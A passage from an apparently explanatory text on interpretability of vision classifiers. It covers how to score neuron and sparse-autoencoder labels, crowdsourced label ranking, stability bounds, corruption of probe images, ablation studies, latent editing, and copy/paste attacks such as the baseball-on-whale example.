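For $p = 0.1$ the AUC is 0.974, which is noticeably below 1. For $p = 0.001$ it is 0.99975, and the drop is too small to notice. The IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases. Sparse autoencoder latents are active on very few images by design, so an AUC near 1 is especially weak evidence for their labels.

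A researcher who tests a label with generated images almost has to use one of the failing measures. The test marks a picture as showing the concept only if the generator drew it from the label, but some control photographs will show the concept too. Because those photographs are left unmarked, a measure sensitive to missing marks would penalize good labels. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring reliability with generated images and coverage with human raters, then combining the two scores. Another option is to have a model judge whether the label fits each image, including the control photographs.

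Passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good measure, so they also compared measures on units whose correct concept is known, such as output units. Each measure scored every pairing of a unit with a concept, and was then graded on how consistently it ranked the correct pairs above the others, with 1 being perfect. Correlation did best (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87). IoU reached 0.81, hardly better than reliability alone (0.80), and coverage reached 0.67. Reliability probably does so well here because most of the wrong concepts are unrelated to the unit.

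The choice of measure can change which labeling method ranks highest. On a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, Zaigrajew and colleagues found that Describe-and-Dissect tied for the lowest AUC of four methods (0.84) but had the highest correlation (0.057). Their own method, LINE, had the highest AUC (0.94) but a correlation of 0.036.

### A crowdsourced ranking

In their June 2025 crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues set out to measure correlation with human judgements. Paying three people to check one label against all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost about $600. Random sampling doesn't help much, because if a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a sample of 90 images will miss it about 91% of the time.

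Their solution is *importance sampling*, which draws informative images more often and then gives them less weight. The probability $q_i$ of drawing image $i$ is roughly proportional to

$$\left|\frac{a_i - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}\cdot\frac{s_i - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}\right|,$$

where $s_i$ is SigLIP's estimate of how well the label fits. Most of the sample therefore consists of images that activate the unit strongly and probably show the concept. To correct for this, each image's contribution to the correlation is multiplied by $(1/n)/q_i$. An image that is 50 times as likely to enter the sample as under random sampling counts for one fiftieth as much. This gave the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images.

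The other difficulty is that raters made mistakes in about 13% of their judgements. For a rare concept, false alarms can easily outnumber real sightings. If a concept has a 1% chance of being in an image and two raters both say that it is there, Bayes' rule gives a probability of

$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31.$$

A majority vote would have counted this as certain. Replacing the fixed 1% with SigLIP's estimate for each image reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of five.

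The full study covered 100 units in a late layer of each of two ImageNet networks, with five labels per unit. Two people rated each of 90 images per label, at a cost of 72 cents per label and $720 in total. In a pilot with five units, this design had an average error of 12 to 16% of the true correlation. The table shows the results with a fixed 1% starting probability and with SigLIP's estimates:

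| Method | ResNet-50, fixed 1% | ResNet-50, SigLIP | Vision transformer, fixed 1% | Vision transformer, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation, one concept | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |

Linear explanations came first in every column, though the SigLIP columns may favour them because SigLIP also chose their concepts. On the ResNet, their lead over Describe-and-Dissect shrank from 0.045 to 0.021 in the column with the fixed probability, and CLIP-Dissect fell to third place, though SigLIP still guided the choice of images there. The order of the last three methods differed between the networks, so there is little reason to prefer one of them overall.

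The fact that all the scores are low matters more than their ranking. A correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activations. Rating errors lower the scores somewhat, and a single concept can't fully describe a polysemantic unit, but these labels are clearly far from complete descriptions. Crowd workers are also poorly suited to judging labels that require expertise, such as those for units in medical networks.

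### How much a score says about other images

A label can score higher than other labels on one collection of images by luck. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) derive a limit on how much luck can contribute. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, because it involves searching for a human concept that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches a human concept. Results about how well a trained network generalizes therefore have counterparts for labels.

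Let $\text{sim}(c)$ be the similarity between the unit and concept $c$ over all images of a certain kind, and $\widehat{\text{sim}}(c)$ the similarity measured on the probe dataset. The bound has two conditions: the list of candidate concepts $\mathcal{C}$ is finite, and the probe images are independent draws from the same distribution. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\big|\widehat{\text{sim}}(c) - \text{sim}(c)\big| \le r \quad \text{for every } c \text{ on the list},$$

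where $r$ depends on the measure, the number of images and $\delta/|\mathcal{C}|$. It follows that the chosen label $\hat c$ is nearly as good as the best label $c^*$ on the list:

$$\text{sim}(\hat c) \ge \text{sim}(c^*) - 2r.$$

The factor of 2 is there because the measured score can be too high by $r$ for the chosen label and too low by $r$ for the best one. If the measure is accuracy and there are $n$ images,

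$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{C}|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 concepts, 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives $r = 0.010$, so the chosen label's accuracy is within about two percentage points of the best possible. A list of 20,000 words raises $r$ only to 0.012. But accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts, because if a unit is active on 1% of images, a label that never applies is right 99% of the time.

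For IoU, the same formula applies, but $n$ counts only the images where the unit is active or the concept is present. If there are 700 such images, $r$ rises to 0.087 and the guarantee allows a gap of 0.17. Many of the IoU scores that network dissection reports are lower than that, so the bound is of little use for them. Counting pixels instead of images would make $n$ much larger, but neighbouring pixels are not independent. The AUC has a similar problem, because its effective number of images falls roughly in proportion to the concept's frequency.

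Even a tight bound would apply only to the list of concepts and the kind of images used. It wouldn't show that the best concept on the list fits the unit well, or that the label would be accurate on a different kind of photograph.

Yan and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a label is stable. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the probe images, with replacement, and label the unit again. After 100 rounds, they report the most frequent labels that together account for at least 95 of the results. A unit might then get the set "dog, fur" instead of a single label. In their examples from a ResNet-50, network dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, perhaps because it uses the location of the activity. CLIP-Dissect's labels were more varied and included odd ones such as "fostering", but it sometimes found a concept that network dissection had missed.

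They prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept, provided that the concept is on the list and beats every other by a fixed margin. The proof treats the 100 rounds as independent experiments, but they all reuse the same probe images. A bias in those images would affect every round, so the stated probability deserves some caution. A stable label can also be inaccurate, since the sports-field unit could get the label "bullring" in every round.

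### How the choice of images changes a label

If the 80 balls that aren't tennis balls were removed from the opening example, "tennis ball" and "ball" would fit exactly the same images, and no measure could distinguish them. A probe dataset needs images that fit one plausible label but not another, which is hard to arrange in advance for labels nobody has thought of yet.

The mix of images also affects the score even when the best label stays the same. Suppose a unit is active on 90% of images with balls and 5% of images without them. In a collection of 1,000 images, 100 of them with balls, it is active on 90 images with balls and 45 others, so the IoU for "ball" is $90/(100 + 45) = 0.62$. If only 10 of the 1,000 images have balls, the IoU is $9/(10 + 49.5) = 0.15$, although the unit responds to balls in the same way. IoU scores from different collections are therefore not comparable, and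 neither are correlations.

Slight changes to the pixels can also change the labels, even when the collection of images stays the same. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to every probe image and relabelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier. The noise levels are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and even the strongest noise is hard to see.

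| Standard deviation of the noise | Network dissection labels that changed | MILAN labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.02 | 6% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 42% |

MILAN's figures are less certain because two sentences can differ in wording and mean the same thing. The researchers counted a description as changed if its similarity to the original fell below a cut-off, which they chose by reading 500 pairs. Some of the descriptions counted as changed are probably paraphrases. Network dissection's labels probably change because many units have two labels with almost equal IoU, so a slight disturbance swaps them. Reporting the runner-up and its score along with the label would show where this could happen.

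Deliberate changes are far more effective. To change a unit's label from $c$ to a target $t$, Srivastava and colleagues look for a small change $\delta$ to each selected image $x$ that minimizes

$$\bar a_c(x + \delta) - \bar a_t(x + \delta),$$

where $\bar a_c$ is the unit's average activation over the pixels that show $c$. This lowers the unit's activity on the old concept and raises it on the new one. In one example, they altered 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images by at most 3 of the 255 brightness steps. A unit labelled "bus" then got the label "bed", with an IoU of 0.17.

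Changes of up to 4 steps in fewer than 10% of the images altered network dissection's label for 96% of the units tested in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. Changes aimed at a specific label produced it for 49%. The changes are designed for one unit at a time, so a single corrupted image collection would not necessarily alter 96% of the labels at once. Labels for objects, parts, scenes and materials were easier to change than those for colours and textures.

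This attack leaves the network unchanged, whereas the tricks that Geirhos and colleagues describe require changing it. The attacker needs access to the network only to compute gradients. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor who checks a model for units that respond to skin colour and relies on the developer for suitable images. A developer who wanted to hide such units could supply corrupted images. Testing the classifier's accuracy on them would probably not expose the corruption, since corrupting the images in an attack on MILAN lowered accuracy by less than 2%. An auditor using a public collection such as Broden can compare the files with the original. If the images are private, it is safer to collect some independently and see whether the labels stay the same.

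## Removing units to see whether the classifier depends on them

A unit's label describes what activates the unit, which depends on the weights leading into it, while its effect on the classifier's answers depends on the weights leading out. If the outgoing weights are close to zero, or their effects cancel in later layers, a unit could track snow perfectly without ever changing an answer. Ablation can reveal this, unlike IoU, correlation and the other scores for labels, which use only the unit's activations.

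### The procedure

An ablation experiment has these steps:

1. Measure the intact classifier's accuracy, both overall and for each class.
2. Force the unit's output to zero at every position, for every image. Setting the filter's weights and constant to zero has the same effect.
3. Run the images again without changing or retraining anything else, and record each drop in accuracy.
4. Restore the unit and repeat with the next one.
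5. To study a group, rank the units by the damage that each removal does on training images, remove the top ones together, and measure the result on held-out images.

Bau and colleagues point out that studies of network compression remove many units and then recover the accuracy by retraining. This shows that a network can learn to do without those units, but it may have depended on them before retraining.

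Using separate images for ranking and scoring guards against units that look important only by chance. Suppose that removing a useless unit changes four answers in a class of 100 images, and that each change is equally likely to help or hurt. All four changes hurt with a probability of 1/16, so among 512 useless units, there would be about 32 whose removal seems to lower accuracy on the class by four percentage points. On new images, removing one of these 32 would do no more damage than removing any other useless unit.

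### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that look most meaningful are also the most important. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class with the index

$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation on all the others. A unit that averages 6 on one class and 2 on the rest has an index of 0.5. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

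In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity for classes and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers produced nearly all of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units, including activation maximization, may be misleading. They added that they had tested selectivity for classes, and that selectivity for features might be different.

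In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and ResNet-18 and also measured accuracy on each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet scene classifier responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom".

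These numbers are compatible because every class has the same number of test images, which makes the overall drop the average of the class drops:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k .$$

With 365 classes, an overall drop of 0.2 points means the changes in the individual classes add up to a net loss of about 73 points. The two bed-related classes account for 38 of those points.

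The formula also explains how selective units can seem unimportant. If removing one unit lowers accuracy on a single class by 36.5 points and doesn't affect the others, overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points. If removing another unit lowers accuracy on every class by half a point, overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points. Measured by overall accuracy, the second unit is five times as important, although no class depends on it much.

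Zhou and colleagues found that removing selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as in the earlier study, but more damage to the worst-affected class. A unit's IoU with its best-matching concept also predicted the damage to that class, though less strongly. For more than half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 percentage points. The largest drop was 50 points, for "waterfall".

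The largest of 365 class drops is bound to be partly luck, even with 200 test images per class. Luck also inflates the largest drops for random directions, so they make a useful comparison. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated back. The largest class drops were clearly smaller than for real units, so the units' specialization is not just an effect of picking the worst class.

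A simple classifier can use a unit's IoU scores to predict, with limited accuracy, which class will be harmed most by removing the unit. Trained on units from three AlexNets and tested on units from two others, it named the right class for 38.7% of the units, compared with about 0.3% for choosing among 365 classes at random. A unit's concept scores therefore carry information about its role, but the predictions were still wrong for most units.

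### Training without selective units

How much a network depends on single units varies with its training. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Zhou and colleagues trained with dropout, switching off a random half of the units in the last convolutional layer at each step. Single units in that layer were less important to each class than without dropout, and network dissection found fewer units to label. Units in the preceding layer became more important to particular classes.

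Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that ablation can only show what happens when a unit disappears from a network that was trained with it. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. They therefore added a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\bar s,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average selectivity of the units. Because training minimizes the loss, a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it.

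Discouraging selectivity raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by more than two points. Reducing selectivity in a ResNet-20 by a factor of 2.5 did not lower its accuracy on CIFAR-10, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around two points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. When selectivity was discouraged, even the most selective mixtures of units became less selective, so the networks had not simply moved the selectivity from single units to mixtures. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports a follow-up study in which less selective networks were more robust to naturalistic corruptions of their images.

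These networks show that good classifiers don't need class-selective units. But an ordinary scene classifier may still depend on its bed unit, and anyone explaining its answers needs to know whether it does.

### The "ski resort" units

Bau and colleagues did the most detailed ablation study, using the VGG-16 scene classifier whose units they had labelled with a segmentation model. For each class they measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the class's own images and all other images. The four units in the last convolutional layer whose removal most reduced balanced accuracy for "ski resort" had the labels "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree".

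| Units removed, out of 512 | Balanced accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance level | 50% | 0.27% |

Balanced accuracy understates the damage because it averages the share of ski resorts the network recognises with the share of other images it correctly rejects. The intact network has 365 possible answers and rarely calls another scene a ski resort, so the second share is nearly 100%. Its balanced accuracy of 81.4% therefore means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, because (63 + 100)/2 is roughly 81.4. By the same calculation, it recognises about 28% without the four units and 7% without the twenty.

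The twenty units also matter to classes other than "ski resort". Overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, but over 365 classes that adds up to about 255 points, and "ski resort" accounts for only about 56 of them. The other 200 or so come from other classes, perhaps those with snow or mountains.

The 77.7% score with only twenty units left needs more caution because the network now gets almost every other class wrong, so it may well call many other scenes ski resorts. Recognising 85% of ski resorts while mistaking 30% of other scenes for them would give nearly the same score, 77.5%. The twenty units evidently carry a lot of information about ski resorts, but this doesn't mean they could replace the original network.

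The pattern holds for the other classes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by 3.6 points.

Bau and colleagues chose the four units for their importance and then looked up their labels, so they didn't pick the units for matching ski resorts. Whether the labels fit ski resorts is still a judgement made after seeing them, and people can connect a ski resort with many other objects.

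They also counted the classes for which each unit was among the four most important. Units important to many classes had higher IoUs than units important to one class or none. One explanation is that a network benefits from having a clean tree unit when many scenes contain trees. The fixed threshold may also contribute, because it limits the IoU of concepts that cover very few pixels, and such concepts are probably useful for fewer scenes.

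### Pixel-level attacks seen through important units

The same units can be used to study adversarial examples made of faint pixel noise. Bau and colleagues started with a photograph that the network correctly classified as a ski resort. Using C&W, a standard optimization method, they found a change too small for a person to notice that made the network classify the photograph as a bedroom. They then compared the activation maps of the four most important units for each class before and after the attack.

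The snow, mountain, house and tree units became less active. Units for beds, people's heads and sofas became more active where the photograph shows none of these things. Bau and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 images with various wrong classes as targets. Peak activations changed most in the units important to the original class or the target class.

This is partly expected, because the attack has to make the wrong class win, and ablation had already identified the units that the two classes depend on most. But the attack could have worked through tiny changes spread evenly over all 512 units, and it did not. A more direct test would be to put the important units' original activation maps back into the attacked network and see whether it predicts "ski resort" again.

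A label that is accurate on ordinary photographs can still be wrong on images made to fool the classifier. On the attacked image, a unit labeled "bed" is active even though there is no bed.

### What ablation can miss or exaggerate

Zero may be an unnatural value for a unit. If a unit's activation normally lies between 4 and 6, a constant zero gives the later layers an input that did not occur in training, and the damage may come from that rather than from lost information. An alternative is to fix the unit at its average activation. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 networks and found that using the average did significantly more damage.

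A likely reason is that many units are at zero most of the time. If a unit is at 10 on 5% of images and at 0 on the rest, its average is 0.5. Setting it to zero changes its output on only 5% of images, but setting it to 0.5 changes its output on all of them. So zero is a reasonable choice for a unit that is usually inactive. For a unit that is always active, trying both values makes sense.

A harder problem is that units work together. Suppose two units both have an activation of 1, and a class's score depends on them in one of three ways:

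| Score | Drop without unit 1 | Drop without unit 2 | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1 + a_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $\max(a_1, a_2)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\min(a_1, a_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, each unit can replace the other, so removing them one at a time makes both look useless. Leavitt and Morcos warn about this redundancy and cite an experiment by Amjad and colleagues in which selectivity seemed beneficial only when several units were removed together. In the third row, the score depends on both units, so adding up their separate effects would be wrong.

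Removing one unit may have no effect if another duplicates it, so researchers usually remove units in groups. Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search that removes the most damaging unit for a class, tests all the remaining units again and removes the next. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on a class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. The search can still miss a pair of perfect duplicates, because it tests units one at a time. Hidden duplicates can't matter much for "ski resort", though, because removing its top twenty units reduced accuracy nearly to chance, which wouldn't have happened if other units could have replaced them.

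### Editing autoencoder latents

If the network spreads a concept over many units, the latent of a sparse autoencoder may be a better thing to remove. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, uses latents to make permanent changes to a classifier's weights. He trained an autoencoder on the 512 values that a ResNet-18 passes to its final layer. The network had learned to distinguish ten classes, including "church", "golf ball" and "petrol pump". To suppress a latent, SALVE changes the weight $w_{ij}$ from unit $j$ to class $i$ to

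$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\; 1 - \alpha|c_j|),$$

where $c_j$ is unit $j$'s share in the latent's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A plus sign in place of the minus enhances the latent instead.

Suppressing the main "church" latent reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and hardly affected the other classes. Another latent responded to towers, both on churches and in old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, probably because the network also recognises churches by other features, such as stained glass. Someone reading only the labels would have expected the opposite, since a tower seems more typical of a church.

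Flovik also calculates the strength at which the edit cancels all the evidence for a class in one image. For weak edits, this is approximately

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}x_j}{\sum_j |c_j|\,w_{ij}x_j},$$

where $x_j$ is unit $j$'s activation. Suppose three units contribute 4, 1 and −2 to the logit, and their shares in the latent are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The logit is 3 and the denominator is 2.1, so $\alpha_{\text{crit}}$ is about 1.43. A low value means that the class relies heavily on units that belong to the latent. The answer may change before this point, as soon as another class has a higher logit.

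This edit only approximates an ablation of the latent, because it weakens the units that make up the latent's direction even on images where the latent is inactive. At high strengths, it completely removes the units that contribute most to that direction. Two other editing methods had a similar effect on the target class, so the result doesn't depend on this particular formula. But this was an easy case, because the autoencoder sits right before the output of a ten-class network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the classes shared more latents and the side effects were larger.

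*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) reports a very different result for a ConvNeXt that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft. Sharma chose eight autoencoder latents associated with parts such as landing gear and cockpits, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most. Setting a latent to zero at every position lowered the correct class's logit by only 0.098 on average and never changed the predicted class. Zeroing random latents had almost no effect. The drops were measured against a run with the autoencoder's reconstruction but no latent removed, so that reconstruction errors wouldn't count as effects of the latent.

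Blurring the image around the same patches lowered the logit by 4.5 and changed 22% of the answers, compared with 4.5% of answers for random regions. However, the blurred area can cover nine of the 49 positions, and blurring affects everything there, not only what the latent represents. The autoencoder also has 8,192 latents for 768 units, so each latent may hold only a small part of the evidence for an aircraft. Removing related latents together would show whether this explains the weak effect.

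Another autoencoder might divide the evidence differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points and paired up latents with similar directions. The networks were the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, which output lists of numbers instead of classes. Li removed each latent by subtracting its contribution from the layer's real activations, which leaves in place whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the resulting changes in the encoder's output, a pair passes the test when

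$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta_2 - \delta_1 \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_1 \rVert^2} \le 0.25.$$

Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the number of latents. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs. Latents with nearly the same direction can still fail because they may be active on different parts of an image. In SALVE, suppressing a class's main latent had a consistent effect across ten autoencoders, but this test is easier because it measures only accuracy and not the whole output. Repeating the ablation with a second autoencoder is worthwhile before concluding that a network depends on one particular latent.

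## Using labels to build images that fool the classifier

A copy/paste attack tries to activate a unit, rather than removing its signal and measuring the damage as ablation does. Someone pastes an object that fits the unit's label into a photograph and checks whether the classifier's answer moves towards a class that the unit supports. This is a harder test of the label than describing existing photographs, because people have to use the label to help predict the answer for an image that nobody has run through the network before.

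### From a label to a prediction

The reasoning is easiest to follow in the last convolutional layer of a network like ResNet-18. The network averages each unit's activation map into one number, the pooled activation $\bar a_u$, and computes the logit of class $k$ as a weighted sum:

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_u w_{ku}\,\bar a_u .$$

If a patch changes the pooled activations by $\Delta_u$, the logit changes by

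$$\Delta z_k = \sum_u w_{ku}\,\Delta_u .$$

If a unit is labeled "ice" and has a large positive weight into the class "clean room", adding ice to a photograph should raise the "clean room" logit. This prediction uses only one term of the sum, and it assumes that the added ice activates the unit and that the other units don't cancel the effect.

Take an invented photograph with a logit of 5.5 for the true class and 5.0 for another class. If these are the only two classes, the probability of the other class is

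$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{5.5 - 5.0}} = 0.38.$$

A patch raises one unit's pooled activation by 1.0, and the unit has a weight of 0.8 into the other class and none into the true class. The other class's logit rises to 5.8 and its probability to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{5.5 - 5.8}} = 0.57,$$

so the answer changes. Any rise above 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 would have been enough.

To raise a pooled activation by 1.0 on a map of 7 × 7 positions, a patch that affects only nine of them has to raise the activation there by 49/9 ≈ 5.4 on average. A small patch can therefore fail even if the label is right. A large patch hides part of the photograph, which can change the classifier's answer for reasons unrelated to the label. In the example, a plain grey square that lowers the true class's logit by 0.6 and has no other effect changes the answer, because it gives the other class a probability of 0.52.

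No single weight connects a unit in an earlier layer to a class. The gradient of the class's logit with respect to the unit's activation can replace this weight, but it describes the effect of small changes, and a pasted object usually changes the activation a lot.

### The procedure and its controls

An attack based on labels has these steps:

1. Choose a source class, which the photographs really show, and a target class.
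2. List the units with the largest weights into the target class. Units that support the source class just as strongly are of little use.
3. Read their labels and look for a concept that doesn't belong to the target class.
4. Cut an object that fits the concept out of a photograph and paste it into a source image.
5. Compare the unit's activation and the probabilities of both classes before and after.
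6. Repeat this on many source images, and repeat it again with unrelated patches of the same size in the same place.

Pasting in a patch of noise or plain grey shows how much of the effect comes from hiding the original object. An unrelated natural object is a stricter control, since almost any conspicuous object might change the prediction. It also helps to classify the patch being tested by itself. If the classifier already assigns it the target class, pasting it in mostly shows that the classifier can recognise a small picture of that class.

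Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, guard against this by dropping every candidate patch for which the target class is among the classifier's ten most likely answers. They also subtract the rate at which the classifier assigns the target class to unpatched images. If 12% of whale photographs are classified as "shark" without a patch and 40% with one, the success rate is 28%.

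In one control, the researchers cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class, and 10.4% of these patches fooled the classifier at least half the time, compared with 6.9% of the patches from their automated search. A patch that happens to contain part of the target object can therefore fool the classifier often without revealing anything surprising about the network.

### A baseball on a grey whale

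The best-known copy/paste attack came from a method that visualizes combinations of units. Carter and several co-authors introduced it in 2019, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, because units rarely act alone. They built their atlases for GoogLeNet in four steps:

1. Run one million ImageNet training images through the network. For each image, record the activations of all the layer's units at one random position away from the edges.
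2. Arrange these vectors in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that places similar vectors near each other.
3. Lay a grid over the arrangement and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Generate an image for each average by feature visualization.

If $h$ is the vector of activations at a position in the generated image and $v$ is the cell's average, the objective is

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^n} = (h \cdot v)\cos^n\theta,$$

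where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The plain product $h \cdot v$ would also reward large activations in the wrong proportions. For example, if $v$ has length 1, a vector of length 2 at an angle of 60 degrees has the same product with $v$ as a vector of length 1 that points exactly along $v$. With $n = 1$, their scores are 0.5 and 1.

The atlas also estimates which classes each cell supports, using the attribution method from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues arranged the relevant activations along a horizontal axis by how much more they supported one class than the other.

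In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one generated image on the shark side resembled a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but also the red stitching on a baseball. It supported "baseball" more than any other class. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the classification changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

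Invented logits show why only a middle range of sizes works. Suppose that the baseball covers a fraction $f$ of the photograph, and that the logits are $8 - 10f$ for the whale, $6 + 10f$ for the shark and $40f$ for the baseball:

| Share covered | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 | Grey whale |
| 15% | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 | Great white shark |
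| 25% | 5.5 | 8.5 | 10.0 | Baseball |

The attack works here only between 10% and 20%, so an attacker has to try several sizes.

Two other comparisons gave similar results. The "scuba diver" side of a comparison with "snorkel" showed something round, shiny and metallic that strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network apparently uses the same activations for locomotives and air tanks. The "wok" side of a comparison with "frying pan" showed noodles. Adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan lowered the probability of "frying pan", but by less than the other patches lowered the probabilities of their source classes. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set contained more noodles in woks than in frying pans.

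The baseball fools the network because it resembles part of a shark and the network doesn't separate the two well enough. The noodles fool it for a different reason: they often appear in a wok, though they don't look like one. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* describes the noodles as correlated with the right answer without causing it, and compares this to the errors behind unfair or biased models.

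Carter and colleagues then tested sets of ten patches, each on 1,000 ImageNet training images of the source class. The patches changed the classifier's answer to the target class in about 40% of images. This rose to about half when they chose the most effective size and the best of the four corners for each image. According to OpenAI, the noodle patch worked 45% of the time and some others worked up to 93% of the time. Since the average was about 40%, other patches must have failed on most images.

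The larger rate needs a control patch whose corner and size are chosen the same way, because choosing the best ones gives any patch several chances per image. Carter and colleagues compared their patches with random noise to check that the attacks weren't just hiding the original object, but that comparison doesn't test whether other natural objects would also have worked. They acknowledge that many comparisons between classes suggest no such patch, that some suggested patches have no effect, and that they tested only one network.

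The idea came from the atlas, since nobody had thought of looking for baseballs in the shark class before. But the atlas doesn't label single units. Each cell averages many activation vectors, so one picture could mix a group of baseball activations with a neighbouring group of shark activations. The patch experiment makes this less of a concern, because a real baseball raised the probability of "great white shark".

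### Edits suggested by formulas

Mu and Andreas started from single units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier. Because the units were in that layer, they could read each unit's weight for each class directly and combine it with the logical formula they had found for the unit. Many of the units with the largest weights made sense for their class. For example, units for water, foliage and rivers supported "swimming hole". Such units are of little use to an attacker, because adding more water and foliage to a scene may really make it look like a swimming hole. Mu and Andreas therefore chose units whose formulas suggested polysemanticity or an accidental correlation.

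| Original scene | Edit | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming hole | Make the water blue | Grotto |
| Corridor | Add an igloo | Clean room |
| Street | Add a cradle | Fire escape |
| Forest path | Add laundry machines | Viaduct |

The cradle probably comes from the unit that responds to vertical rails, whose formula contains both "cradle" and "fire escape". The igloo comes from a unit that supports "clean room" and also responds to ice.

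The swimming hole edit differs from the others because it is meant to make a unit less active. The unit's formula describes water that isn't blue. Recolouring the water blue removes the non-blue water that activated the unit, so the edit could work even if blue itself has no effect on the unit. The result therefore need not contradict Hesse and colleagues' finding that pasting in the concepts after NOT in such formulas suppresses units no more than random patches do.

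Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of the three pasted objects. When the object was too small, the classifier's answer didn't change. Above that size, the igloo worked quite reliably and the cradle less so. With some versions of the laundry machines, the classifier gave a related class, such as "aqueduct" instead of "viaduct".

Mu and Andreas also ran the edited images through an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161 trained on the same scenes. Blue water changed the prediction to "grotto" in many of the networks, and they conclude that the networks had learned a bias in the training data. The igloo didn't have the same effect on the other networks, so the link between igloos and clean rooms seems to be specific to the ResNet-18.

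An attack that also fools other networks is more useful, but it is weaker evidence that the unit causes the mistake. The other networks don't contain the unit that suggested the edit, yet they make the same mistake, so the association between blue water and grottoes doesn't depend on that unit. An attack that works on only one network, like the igloo attack, is more consistent with a cause specific to that network.

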